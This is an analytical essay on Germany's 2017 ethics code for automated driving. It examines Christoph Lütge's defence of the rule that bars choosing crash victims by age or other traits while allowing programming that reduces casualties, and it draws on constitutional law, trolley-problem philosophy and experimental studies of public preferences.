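# Christoph Lütge's defence of Germany's ethics code for automated driving

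## What did the German ethics commission decide, and what was Lütge's part in it?

In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel working for Germany's federal transport ministry, published a code of ethics for self-driving cars with 20 rules (the Code). The disputed rule is the ninth, which covers crashes that a car can no longer avoid. It forbids programmers to choose among the possible victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or to sacrifice one person to save others. Yet it leaves room for software that reduces the number of people hurt. These parts are not obviously consistent. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who sat on the commission, has defended the combination since 2017.

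### The commission

Transport minister Alexander Dobrindt appointed the panel in July 2016, and it first met on 30 September. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired its 14 members. The others included a former federal public prosecutor, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of the federation of consumer organisations, the president of the motoring club ADAC, and professors of law, computing and technology assessment. Two were carmaker executives, Renata Jungo Brüngger of Daimler's board of management and Ulrich Eichhorn, who ran research and development at VW.

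In the abstract of *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, Lütge (2017) describes the panel as a broadly composed committee of independent experts. The panel was certainly broad, but it is harder to call two of its members independent, because they were executives whose employers would have to build cars to these rules. However, nothing in the published report ties any rule to them or to any other member.

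The members met five times in full session, tried out experimental cars, and questioned outside experts in January 2017. Five working groups did the preparatory work. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg, chaired the group on unavoidable harm, the most relevant here. Lütge chaired none of them. He was also fairly new to the subject. According to Porsche's *The conscience of artificial intelligence* (2020), he knew little about AI until he tried a highly automated car on the motorway from Munich to Ingolstadt in 2016. According to his chair at TUM, he contributed the viewpoint of business ethics. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the result in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

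### What the rules require

The commission wrote mainly for what the industry calls Levels 4 and 5. At Level 4 the driver can hand all the driving to the car under defined conditions, such as certain roads and speeds. At Level 5 the car drives everywhere by itself. The members were writing rules for future cars, and they admitted that no car of the time had the information needed to predict the outcome of a crash reliably.

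Rule 2 allows automated cars on the road only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The comparison is of total harm, so a type of car can pass even if it kills some people whom a human driver would have spared, provided it spares more. Rule 3 confirms this by accepting risks that engineers cannot remove, as long as the balance is positive. Armin Grunwald, a member of the commission, had pressed for this wider view when the panel first met. In Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), he argued that the ethical problem with road traffic lies mostly in its normal operation, which was killing about 3,500 people a year in Germany, and hardly at all in borderline cases.

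Rule 5 covers those borderline cases. A dilemma situation is an emergency in which every manoeuvre open to the car harms someone. The commission first says that engineers should keep cars out of such situations. They can restrict the cars to traffic they can handle, fit better sensors and brakes, warn people at risk, and have the car drive defensively. Road builders can help with "intelligent" infrastructure.

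If prevention fails, Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. The commission recognised that damage to property can injure people later, for instance if the car hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill, or if a crash brings down a city's power grid. A car would have to foresee all these effects to fully minimise injuries. The members still kept the simple ranking, because engineers could build it and it would do the most good in most cases.

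Rule 8 deals with choices between one life and another, for which the commission declined to give a standard answer. Such choices depend on the particular situation and on people behaving unpredictably, so no programmer can settle them in advance in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The commission based part of its reasoning on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, since a court can take account of the special circumstances. The court makes that judgment afterwards, when it knows who was at risk, and the commission did not think it could readily be turned into a decision that a programmer makes before anyone knows who will be hurt. Instead, it wanted a public agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

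Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering at Darmstadt, commented in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that the rules provide hardly any concrete instructions for programmers, and he gave Rule 8 as an example.

Rule 9 is more definite. It has three parts and a further clause:

- No personal features. The car may not distinguish between possible victims by traits such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
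- No offsetting of victims. In the original, by the Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren (2017), the word is *Aufrechnung*, which Germans use for setting one debt off against another. Nobody may treat one person's death as paid for by the survival of others.
- General harm reduction. "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- Uninvolved people. Those who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who do not. A car may not save its passenger by driving into someone on the pavement, for example.

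The third part has the weakest wording and has attracted the most interpretation. The commission explained that such programming could be acceptable if it lowers the risk for every road user equally, before anyone can identify the victims. It also conceded that its members had not agreed on every case, in particular where several lives are already in immediate danger. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, an article on the criminal law of emergencies, notes that the commission deliberately left unclear which situations the sentence covers. The federal government took a narrow view. In the action plan it sent to parliament that August, it treated the other parts of Rule 9 as strict conditions and wrote that harm reduction could be justifiable only within them (Bundesregierung, 2017).

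The last clause is also incomplete, because the commission did not define who counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement surely does, but a cyclist in the next lane is a harder case. The commission held that people in the car have no duty to give up their lives for others, so the clause cannot mean that the car must always protect others before its passengers.

The remaining rules are less contentious. Liability shifts from the driver towards the makers and operators of the system, and car users decide who gets their data. The car must record whether a person or the system is in control, must not hand control back to the driver abruptly, and must be able to reach a safe state without human help.

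### The ideas behind the dispute

A trolley case is a thought experiment in which someone can divert a deadly threat from several people to fewer. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gave the best-known example in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. Both can save five people by killing one, yet most people accept this from the driver and are appalled by it from the judge. Foot argued that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. On her account, the judge would injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the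 duty to help. German lawyers knew such cases before Foot wrote, as the commission's reference for the trolley problem is a 1951 article by Hans Welzel in a criminal-law journal.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone's well-being. It belongs to a wider family, consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, works through what this would mean on the road. Your car meets a school bus on a narrow road beside a cliff. A collision would put 30 people at risk, including you, and each would have a one-in-three chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 30 × 1/3 = 10. Driving off the cliff kills one person for certain, namely you. On this arithmetic the car should go over the cliff, and the answer stays the same as long as the average risk in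 the collision is above one in 30. (The English text of the Code puts the protection of people above "all other utilitarian considerations", but the German word means considerations of usefulness in general. Rule 2 is not a verdict on the moral theory.)

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are forbidden however much good they would do. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, this is because a person must never be used merely as a tool for other people's ends. The commission gave the ban on torturing prisoners as an example, and it saw the same thinking in a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling against sacrificing innocent people to save others. It added that a modern constitutional state reserves absolute bans for borderline cases and otherwise weighs one good against another. The Code follows this pattern, with harms weighed in Rules 2 and 7 and bans set out in the first two parts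 of Rule 9.

Crash optimisation means choosing the manoeuvre in an unavoidable crash by calculating which does the least expected harm. Lin describes the tool for this, a cost function, which assigns an expected cost to each option and picks the lowest. In its simplest form the cost of a manoeuvre *m* is

C(*m*) = Σ pᵢ(*m*) × hᵢ(*m*)

where pᵢ is the probability that the manoeuvre injures person *i*, hᵢ is the severity of the injury, and the sum runs over everyone at risk. An early proposal of this sort came from Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, who wanted a system that rewards behaviour minimising "global damage". It would follow rules that most people accept: injury is better than death, damage to property is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. The second of these is close to Rule 7, so the distance between the Code and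 the optimisers is smaller than it may look. A programmer who wanted to favour the young would multiply each term in the sum by a weight for age, and Rule 9 plainly rules that weight out. Whether it also rules out the sum is much less clear.

### Lütge's article and his interview

Lütge's twelve-page commentary came out in *Philosophy & Technology* on 24 September 2017, three months after the Code. The journal accepted it five days after receiving it. Its stated aim is to present the main ethical topics of the guidelines and the discussions behind them from a participant's perspective. TUM's publication record lists it as peer reviewed, as a contribution to practice, and as work commissioned by a government agency. It is best read as an insider's account, useful for knowing what the commission's members had in mind but not an independent test of whether they were right.

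According to the abstract, a broad ethics code for automated cars had rarely, if ever, come before the actual regulation. The German Code did so for Level 4 cars, since parliament passed the German Act on Autonomous Driving only in 2021. For cars that still need a driver, the timing was closer. According to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017), the amended Road Traffic Act, which dealt with these cars, took effect on 21 June 2017, one day after the commission presented its report.

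Lütge gave his own reasons in a 2017 TUM interview, *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replied that human dignity is inviolable, so a car must not decide based on anyone's characteristics. The interviewer objected that most drivers would probably spare the child. Lütge answered that a driver is a human being with a moral framework who chooses in the moment, whereas the Code is about programming a system for future situations.

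Lütge then gave his own example, in which a car is on a narrow road with a cliff face on one side and a drop on the other when a child appears too close for the car to stop in time. He said programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible. This fits the commission's view that nobody in the car owes others their life. It fits less well with the clause on uninvolved people, because the child has done nothing to create the risk except be on the road, while the driver has chosen to travel by car.

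Lütge reported that the commission had debated the question of numbers at length and concluded that "one can justify a reduction in the number of casualties". This is firmer than the commission's own wording, "may be justifiable", and the commission also left a disagreement on the question open. The Porsche profile, first printed in 2019, goes further than Lütge and states that programming to minimise injuries "is permitted", though those are the magazine's words, not a quotation from him.

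## Why may a car reduce the number of victims but not choose among them?

Suppose that a car's brakes fail and it can hit either five people or one. Software that always steers towards the one person will reduce the number of victims, which Rule 9 says may be justifiable. But it also kills one person to save five, which looks like the offsetting of victims that Rule 9 prohibits. The two parts of the rule are consistent only if programming a car to reduce deaths differs from deciding to sacrifice someone. Lütge and the commission say it does, because programmers write the software before anyone knows who the victims will be.

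### The hijacked plane

The ban on offsetting victims follows a court judgment about aircraft. In January 2003, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 still recent, an armed man hijacked a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The German parliament later passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005, which let the armed forces shoot down a plane if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent the attack. Six people who often flew challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

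One ground was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this kind of emergency. The other was the dignity of the passengers and crew. They are helpless, and a state that shoots them down to save others treats them as objects in its rescue operation. The Court went through the reasons why their deaths might be acceptable and rejected them all:

- They consented by boarding. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
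- They will die anyway. The constitution protects a life however little of it remains, and nobody on the ground can be sure that the passengers are doomed.
- They have become part of the weapon. This denies that they are human beings.
- They owe the community a sacrifice. The Court left open whether such a duty could ever exist, but these attacks did not threaten the existence of the state.
- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means that the constitution permits.

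The Court had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, since they created the danger and could end it by giving up their plan.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this judgment, but said that lawmakers should observe it. In 2017 the interviewer from the Technical University of Munich asked Lütge whether reducing casualties contradicted the judgment. He replied that the cases differ ethically in an important way, because the plane holds real people whom we can identify, whereas a car's programming is general and nobody knows or classifies the victims beforehand.

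This reply is incomplete, because the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule. Parliament passed it without knowing which flight it would apply to. The Court heard the six complainants only because they flew often enough that the Act might one day affect them. It struck down the general rule but declined to say how criminal law should treat an actual order to shoot. So not knowing who the victims will be cannot be enough to make a rule acceptable.

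### Lower risk for everyone

The commission requires the program to lower every road user's risk "in equal measure". A program that meets this condition could prefer injury over death, and fewer victims over more, and still respect human dignity, because beforehand it would have been in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms.

The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few of the people who receive it, and nobody knows in advance who they will be, yet everyone has an interest in the lower risk of infection.

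In an invented example of the argument, a town has 600,000 road users. Each year, 12 cars lose their brakes while heading for a group of five people, and each could steer into one person instead. Everyone hit dies, so 60 people die each year if the cars are programmed to go straight and 12 if they are programmed to steer away. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions, steering away reduces each person's yearly risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Someone who knew nothing about their own future would choose the program that steers away.

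If 60,000 of these people are cyclists who often ride alone, they still make up a tenth of the people in the groups, but they are the single person disproportionately often.

| Program and situation | Deaths a year | Risk for each cyclist | Risk for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars keep straight on | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cars steer away; cyclists are alone no more often than others | 12 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
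| Cars steer away; a cyclist is the single person in 4 cases of 12 | 12 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 67,500 |
| Cars steer away; a cyclist is the single person in 10 cases of 12 | 12 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 270,000 |

In the last row, the program still saves 48 lives a year, but it makes cycling more dangerous than it would be if the cars kept straight on. The program is therefore not in the cyclists' interest, so it fails the commission's condition.

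The third row is harder to judge because everyone gains, but the cyclists gain less. Read literally, "in equal measure" rules this program out, even though it is still in everybody's interest, which is the reason for the condition. The commission did not say whether it meant the phrase literally. If it did, the condition would probably rule out almost any real program, since people are not spread evenly over the roads. A looser reading, which requires only that nobody end up worse off, is more practical, but checking it would require accident data for each group of road users.

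In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) ask whether we would accept self-driving cars that harmed fewer people overall if the victims were more often pedestrians. The commission's condition implies that we should not, at least if pedestrians were worse off than before. Rule 2 does not protect pedestrians here, because it compares only total harm.

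The commission already knew of this worry. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke 2016), which the commission cites under the names of Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, discusses software that weighs victims against one another to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Its central topics include higher risks for certain groups and bad incentives. A case in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (Coca-Vila 2017) shows both. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The one without a helmet would die, while the one with a helmet and modern protective gear would suffer only mild injuries. Software that minimises harm would hit the rider with the helmet, which puts careful riders at higher risk and gives them a reason not to wear one. A helmet is not the kind of personal feature that Rule 9 lists, so only the equal-risk condition counts against this choice.

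The same condition helps to explain why the car may reduce the number of victims but not choose them by personal characteristics. If the program weighed gender or physical constitution, one group would face a higher risk from the day the car left the factory. People in that group would know this and could not regard the program as a fair gamble. Age is less clear, since most people are both young and old at some point in their lives. Lütge also gave Porsche a more direct legal reason, that discrimination by age, gender or other criteria would be inconsistent with the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. This agrees with the 2006 judgment, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that every person has dignity regardless of their characteristics or their physical or mental state.

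### Does the argument prove too much?

One could have defended the Aviation Security Act with the same arithmetic. Many people who fly also work in office towers or sit in football stadiums. If a hijacked plane would kill more people on the ground than it carries, a policy of shooting it down might well lower the risk for nearly everyone, before anyone knows which plane will be hijacked. The Court did not discuss this statistical argument, but it probably would not have accepted it. It dismissed the idea that passengers had agreed to the policy, and it held that saving others does not change what the state does to those on board.

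The Code therefore needs another difference between the plane and the car, and there are at least two candidates. The first is certainty, since shooting down an airliner kills practically everyone on board, while a swerving car creates a risk of injury. The commission touches on this when it mentions a "probability forecast". The second is Foot's contrast between the tram driver and the judge. A car with failed brakes is already the danger, like the tram, while a fighter jet intervenes from outside. This second difference seems stronger, though the commission did not rely on it.

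The vaccination comparison does not settle the question either. When a vaccine harms someone, nobody has directed the harm at that person to spare somebody else, whereas the car in the invented town steers into the cyclist because five people are in the other direction. Doctors also exempt patients they know to be at special risk from a vaccine, but there is no obvious way to exempt the cyclists.

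Duty-based critics focus on the moment when the car acts. By then its sensors have detected a particular cyclist, who is as real as any airline passenger. Coca-Vila, a criminal lawyer at Freiburg, concedes that a programmer doesn't know who the victim will be or whether the emergency will ever happen, and that this makes a general rule easier to defend. But he wants the legitimacy of the rules to be judged first of all with the victim in mind.

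In Coca-Vila's main example, about ten young adults run recklessly across a city road. The car can avoid them only by swerving to where it will almost certainly kill an elderly cyclist. Software that minimises harm would swerve. Coca-Vila objects that such software treats everyone involved as a single person, whose losses can be offset by gains. The cyclist has the right not to be killed, and ten other people's need does not cancel it. An ex ante defender could answer that the cyclist will be in the larger group on some other day. However, a person who never runs into the road gains less from this program than a person who often does, so it is again doubtful whether the program meets the equal-risk condition.

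The commission partly agreed with such critics. It refused to conclude from its own argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed every killing or serious injury by an automated car as a wrong. It used airbags to explain how a lawful product can cause a wrong. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks.

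This separates the judgment on the program from the judgment on the death, and it makes sense as a rule about liability. But it is a weak defence of steering into the cyclist, because the airbag has malfunctioned, while the software has done what its programmer intended.

### When the passenger is the one to lose

Utilitarians, by contrast, object that if a program is in everyone's interest beforehand, it should minimise deaths. In the invented town, 48 more people die each year because cars refuse to steer towards the single person. They argue that nobody will be able to explain to the 48 families that the software was respecting their relatives' dignity.

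The question is hardest when the single person is the car's own passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) studied this in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Lütge cites in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*. As Kallioinen and colleagues summarise the results, people thought it more acceptable for a car to endanger fewer lives, even if those lives were its occupants', but they preferred to buy cars that would protect the occupants. When Kallioinen and colleagues showed people simulated crashes from different viewpoints, those who saw the scene as a pedestrian preferred to endanger the people in the car rather than themselves.

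Gogoll and Müller (2017), whom Lütge also cites, argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* that the law should impose one ethics setting on all cars. Their reason is that buyers who choose for themselves will end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's sensible choice makes everyone worse off.

Suppose the single person in the invented town is now a lone passenger, whom the car can sacrifice by driving into a wall, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. If all cars protect their passengers, 60 pedestrians die each year, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for everyone. If all cars minimise deaths, 12 passengers die, a risk of 1 in 50,000. But a buyer who secretly sets one car to protect its passenger faces an even lower risk, because that car won't sacrifice the buyer and other cars will still spare the buyer as a pedestrian. Every buyer has the same incentive,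 so deaths drift back up to 60 a year unless a compulsory setting keeps them at 12.

Coca-Vila reports a practical reply. If the law required cars to sacrifice their passengers, people might not buy them, and the many more lives that safer driving could save would be lost. Nick Belay (2015), whom he quotes, goes further and wants cars to put their passengers' interests above everything else. Coca-Vila rejects this because a passenger's wish to survive does not make it lawful to kill a pedestrian on the pavement. The last clause of Rule 9 leads to the same result.

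In its own reply, the commission appealed to autonomy. It imagined a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and die in their place. If the software steers the car over the cliff, a programmer has made that choice for the driver, and the commission thought this objectionable even when the choice is morally correct. People would no longer make their own life-and-death decisions, and the state might start to prescribe the correct way to die.

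This is a good reason not to program other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers, but it does not explain why passengers should be safer than cyclists. A programmer who makes the car steer into a cyclist has made a choice for her as well. If anything, she has a stronger complaint than the passenger, because she never agreed to travel in the car.

### The cliff and the grazed pedestrians

Lütge's own examples limit harm reduction, and they are harder to combine than they look. In the cliff case, programmers may not sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake for the child. In the same interview with the Technical University of Munich, he said that the severity of injuries matters as well as the number of victims. A car that can graze several people should not kill one person instead.

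The grazing case is ordinary crash optimisation. The car takes the option with more victims because the total harm is smaller, as it would if it used the cost function in Lin's account. This choice is also compatible with the commission's ban, which covers killing and serious injury but not minor injuries such as a bruised leg.

Lütge's version of the cliff case does not distinguish his view from a utilitarian one, because a utilitarian would also brake. If braking gives the child a 50% chance of survival and going over the cliff is certain to kill the driver, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 if the car brakes and 1 if it does not. With three children on the road, which is closer to the commission's version, braking leads to 1.5 expected deaths, so a utilitarian car would go over the cliff. Lütge's stated reason does not depend on the number of people at risk, so his car would presumably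 still brake. He therefore has a harm-minimising rule for minor injuries and an absolute ban on sacrificing the driver.

If the ban also protects the lone cyclist, the two examples are consistent. On that reading, a car may brake, choose the lighter impact and accept bruises to prevent a death, but it may not steer towards someone who was safe and kill them. That position is much more modest than Lütge's answer about casualty numbers suggests, because the interviewer had asked whether the system should count the victims and decide on that basis.

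If the ban does not protect the cyclist, the car may kill her to save five people but may not kill its driver to do so. Such a program would benefit people who travel mostly by car more than people who mostly cycle or walk, so it would fail the commission's test of equal risk. Lütge therefore cannot consistently hold the wide version of harm reduction, the protection of the driver and the equal-risk argument together.

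### Where the commission could not agree

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving refused to let cars sacrifice one person to save several. But it added that a different decision may be necessary if several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is to save as many innocent people as possible. The members wrote that it "would appear reasonable" to demand the course of action in which the fewest people die. They could not fully agree on this, however, and recommended in-depth studies.

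Nida-Rümelin had spoken to the commission about dilemma situations at the hearing in January 2017, and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher about ethical issues that new technologies raise in other fields. The report refers readers to work by both, including an article on automated driving by Dieter and Wolfgang Birnbacher from December 2016.

The exception depends on who counts as already in danger. If a car is sliding towards four people and can still turn slightly, so that it hits one of them instead of three, then all four were in its path and the exception seems to apply. In the brake-failure case, one would normally say that the five are in danger and the cyclist is not, until the car turns. This distinction makes some sense for a human driver, because keeping straight on can mean doing nothing. But software that controls the steering many times a second is never doing nothing, because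 holding the wheel straight is also a command. One could conclude that everyone within the car's reach is in danger from the start. The exception would then cover nearly every dilemma, leaving very little of the ban on offsetting victims.

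## Would weighing age save more life, and should public opinion decide?

Suppose a car must hit and kill either a ten-year-old or an 80-year-old. The child would probably have lived another 70 years and the older person another eight. A car that may not consider age might choose at random. In 100 such crashes it would kill about 50 children and 50 old people, who together would lose about 50 × 70 + 50 × 8 = 3,900 years of life. A car that always spares the child would kill 100 old people, who would lose 800 years. The number of deaths is the same, but the ban on considering personal features leads to the loss of about 3,100 more years of life.

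Anyone who wants cars to reduce harm will find it hard to ignore how many years of life a victim would lose. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, suggest that the disability-adjusted life year, which roughly counts the years of healthy life someone loses, could explain why people in a driving simulator spared the young. A car that used this measure would also be choosing by physical constitution, because a chronically ill person has fewer healthy years to lose than a healthy person of the same age.

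However, counting years does not always save more people. Suppose the car would hit the child slowly, with a 10% chance of killing them, and the older person faster, with a 50% chance. In 100 crashes, steering towards the child would kill ten people, who would lose 700 years of life in total. Steering towards the older person would kill 50, who would lose 400. A car programmed to minimise lost years would therefore steer towards the older person, which would save 300 years but cause 40 more deaths. So whether weighing age saves more life depends on whether we count lives or years, and we cannot settle that by arithmetic.

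Lütge's appeal to human dignity is a reason to count lives. *Collective reflective equilibrium algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* (2025) summarises a similar view held by the philosopher John Harris, that people's lives have equal value as far as they value them equally. An 80-year-old who wants to go on living stands to lose everything, just as the child does. This principle lets a programmer prefer one death to five, so it fits Rule 9 fairly well. But it implies there is no reason to spare the child in the first example, and few people believe that.

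It is also unclear how many years of life are at stake in practice. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, point out that it is extremely hard to estimate how often such dilemmas occur, because drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them.

### An age rule over a whole life

The ex ante argument, which Lütge and the commission use to defend general harm reduction, might even support an age rule. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that spares children protects each person early in life and puts them at greater risk later. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of being in the first example's crash at age ten and again at 80. Compared with a random choice, the age rule removes the risk of being killed at ten and doubles it at 80. Each person exchanges a chance of losing 70 years of life for an equal chance of losing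 eight, which parents choosing for a newborn would surely accept.

The ex ante argument supports the parts of the ban on sex and disability from birth much better than the part on age, because people do not move through those traits over a lifetime as they move through different ages.

One reply is that people who are 80 when an age rule takes effect would only be disadvantaged by it, because it didn't protect them as children. The commission wanted harm reduction to lower every road user's risk, and an age rule would fail that test today. But this is an objection to introducing the rule, and it would weaken as the first children it protected grew old. A permanent ban on weighing age needs another justification, either dignity or the law.

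Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) remark in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* that the German constitution does not recognise age discrimination as illegal. Article 3(3) of the Basic Law does omit age from its list of forbidden grounds, which covers sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, religious or political opinions, and disability. However, Article 3 also makes everyone equal before the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. A statute requiring cars to weigh people's remaining years would be very hard to reconcile with that judgment. Lütge is therefore probably right that age discrimination by cars would violate the Basic Law, but his claim depends on dignity and the right to life. For gender and disability, he can also cite the list in Article 3(3).

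### Age as a predictor of injury

A programmer who counts all lives equally could still want to know people's ages, because age affects who survives a crash. Goodall, in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans on American data about fatal accidents. In a collision between a 20-year-old driver and a 70-year-old driver, the older one is three times as likely to die. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one.

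If a car ignores these facts, its estimates of harm will be less accurate. Suppose that it must hit one of two other cars, one with a driver of 20 and the other with a driver of 70, and that the average risk of death is 10%. Software that knows nothing about the drivers will treat the two options as equal. With invented numbers that keep Evans's ratio, the options look like this:

| In 100 crashes | Car hits the driver of 20 | Car hits the driver of 70 |
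|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in each crash | 5% | 15% |
| Expected deaths | 5 | 15 |
| Years of life left to each driver | 60 | 15 |
| Expected years of life lost | 300 | 225 |

A random choice leads to ten deaths, and a car that always hits the younger driver reduces that to five. This is a stronger objection to the ban than the one from life-years, because it protects the old and doesn't assume that their lives are worth less. But the two objections conflict, since a car that tried to save the most years of life would hit the 70-year-old. If the ban were lifted, programmers would still have to decide how to use information about age.

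Rule 9 seems to bar programmers from using personal traits even to predict injuries. It forbids any distinction by physical constitution, which matters in a crash mainly because it affects how badly someone is hurt, so it is hard to read the rule as a ban only on valuing people differently. Its defenders should admit that the less accurate predictions may lead to some deaths. Lütge's later proposal to estimate harm from speed and impact angle would involve the same loss of accuracy.

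Goodall imagines a car that recognises faces to estimate the age, gender or drunkenness of nearby drivers, and expects many people to find this disturbing. He does not conclude that cars should use such data. He also warns that a car minimising damage would steer towards the motorcyclist with a helmet, as in Coca-Vila's case, or towards the car with the better safety rating. If it measured damage in money, it would hit the cheaper of two cars. If people responded by buying less protection, the software could increase total harm over many crashes, even though it reduces harm in each one.

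His own solution is less clear. He writes that ethics would likely require valuing all humans equally, but where two options lead to similar injuries, he suggests starting from the value-of-life estimates that doctors use, including those for allocating organ transplants. Such estimates can depend on how long a patient will benefit, which would make age a factor again.

### Four seconds to choose

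When people have to choose, most spare the child. The main German evidence comes from Osnabrück University, where researchers put 216 people into a virtual car and kept the data from 189. The average age was 24, and two thirds were men. The car drove at 36 km/h until figures appeared out of the fog in both lanes. Participants had four seconds to change lanes or stay, and the screen went black just before impact. All the figures were male, so their gender could not affect the choice.

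Bergmann and colleagues report that participants spared the larger group in 95.4% of the trials that set one adult against two, four or six. About 90% spared a child instead of an adult or an old man, and 72% spared an adult instead of an old man. The researchers also included a kneeling man, whose head was lower and more exposed. 62% spared him instead of a standing adult, but 79% spared a child instead of him. Participants apparently cared about the likelihood of injury, though less than about age.

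Bergmann and colleagues compare equal treatment, which forbids distinctions by traits such as age, with equal consideration, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight and so allows a longer future to count for more. Participants acted on equal consideration, while the Code requires equal treatment. About 90% also drove onto a pavement and hit one person there to save a group, against the Code's clause on uninvolved people. About 70% drove into a chasm to save five or more, although the commission did not want cars to sacrifice their passengers. The participants' choices fit the Code only in favouring saving more people.

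Faulhaber and colleagues analysed the same 189 people, so their paper does not confirm these results independently, although Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) list the group as two studies in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers. Better support comes from *How does the method change what we measure?* by Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), who tested two further groups in Osnabrück, of 85 and 93 people. Participants spared children in about 90% of cases and the elderly in about 10%, and the results were similar whether they wore a headset or read a text on a screen. These participants were also young, with average ages of 23 and 21. Pucci and Gagliardi found the preference for children in many other experiments, so it is unlikely to be specific to one laboratory.

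The meaning of these choices is less certain. Some of the 189 participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, according to Faulhaber and colleagues, so they may have been choosing whom to injure. Time pressure is another problem. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react. When five pedestrians stood on one side and nobody on the other, only 62.5% of the drivers avoided the five. The rest had obviously failed to react in time, rather than decided it was right to hit five people, and a quick choice between a child and an old man may also depend partly on reflexes.

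### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine website showed visitors drawings of a car whose brakes had failed and asked them, with no time limit, which of two groups the car should kill. The groups differed in number, age, gender, fitness and social status, among other things. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so the young survived in roughly three out of four choices between the two. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

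Awad and colleagues note that the Code's Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and they expect strong public agreement if programmers design cars to do so. The Code's ban on using age, however, "clearly clashes" with their results. They do not ask governments to follow public opinion, but they say a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why. They also say it will inevitably face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

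An explanation does seem necessary, but the backlash is a prediction that the experiment did not test. Visitors chose between drawings, knowing exactly who each person was and who would die. After a real crash, the public would probably hear that the brakes had failed and that the car could not tell a child from a small adult. People may well be angry, but they could be angrier if the car had identified a grandmother and steered towards her.

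The sample is also a problem, as Awad and colleagues admit. Visitors selected themselves, and probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars. Their preference for the young also varied by region. It was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America. If public opinion decided the matter, the rules on age might have to differ from country to country.

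### When equality is an option

Participants in the Moral Machine could not answer that age should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, and made similar choices for the other traits. A second group could also answer that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose to treat men and women equally. When the choice was between children and the elderly, about 80% of the second group chose equal treatment.

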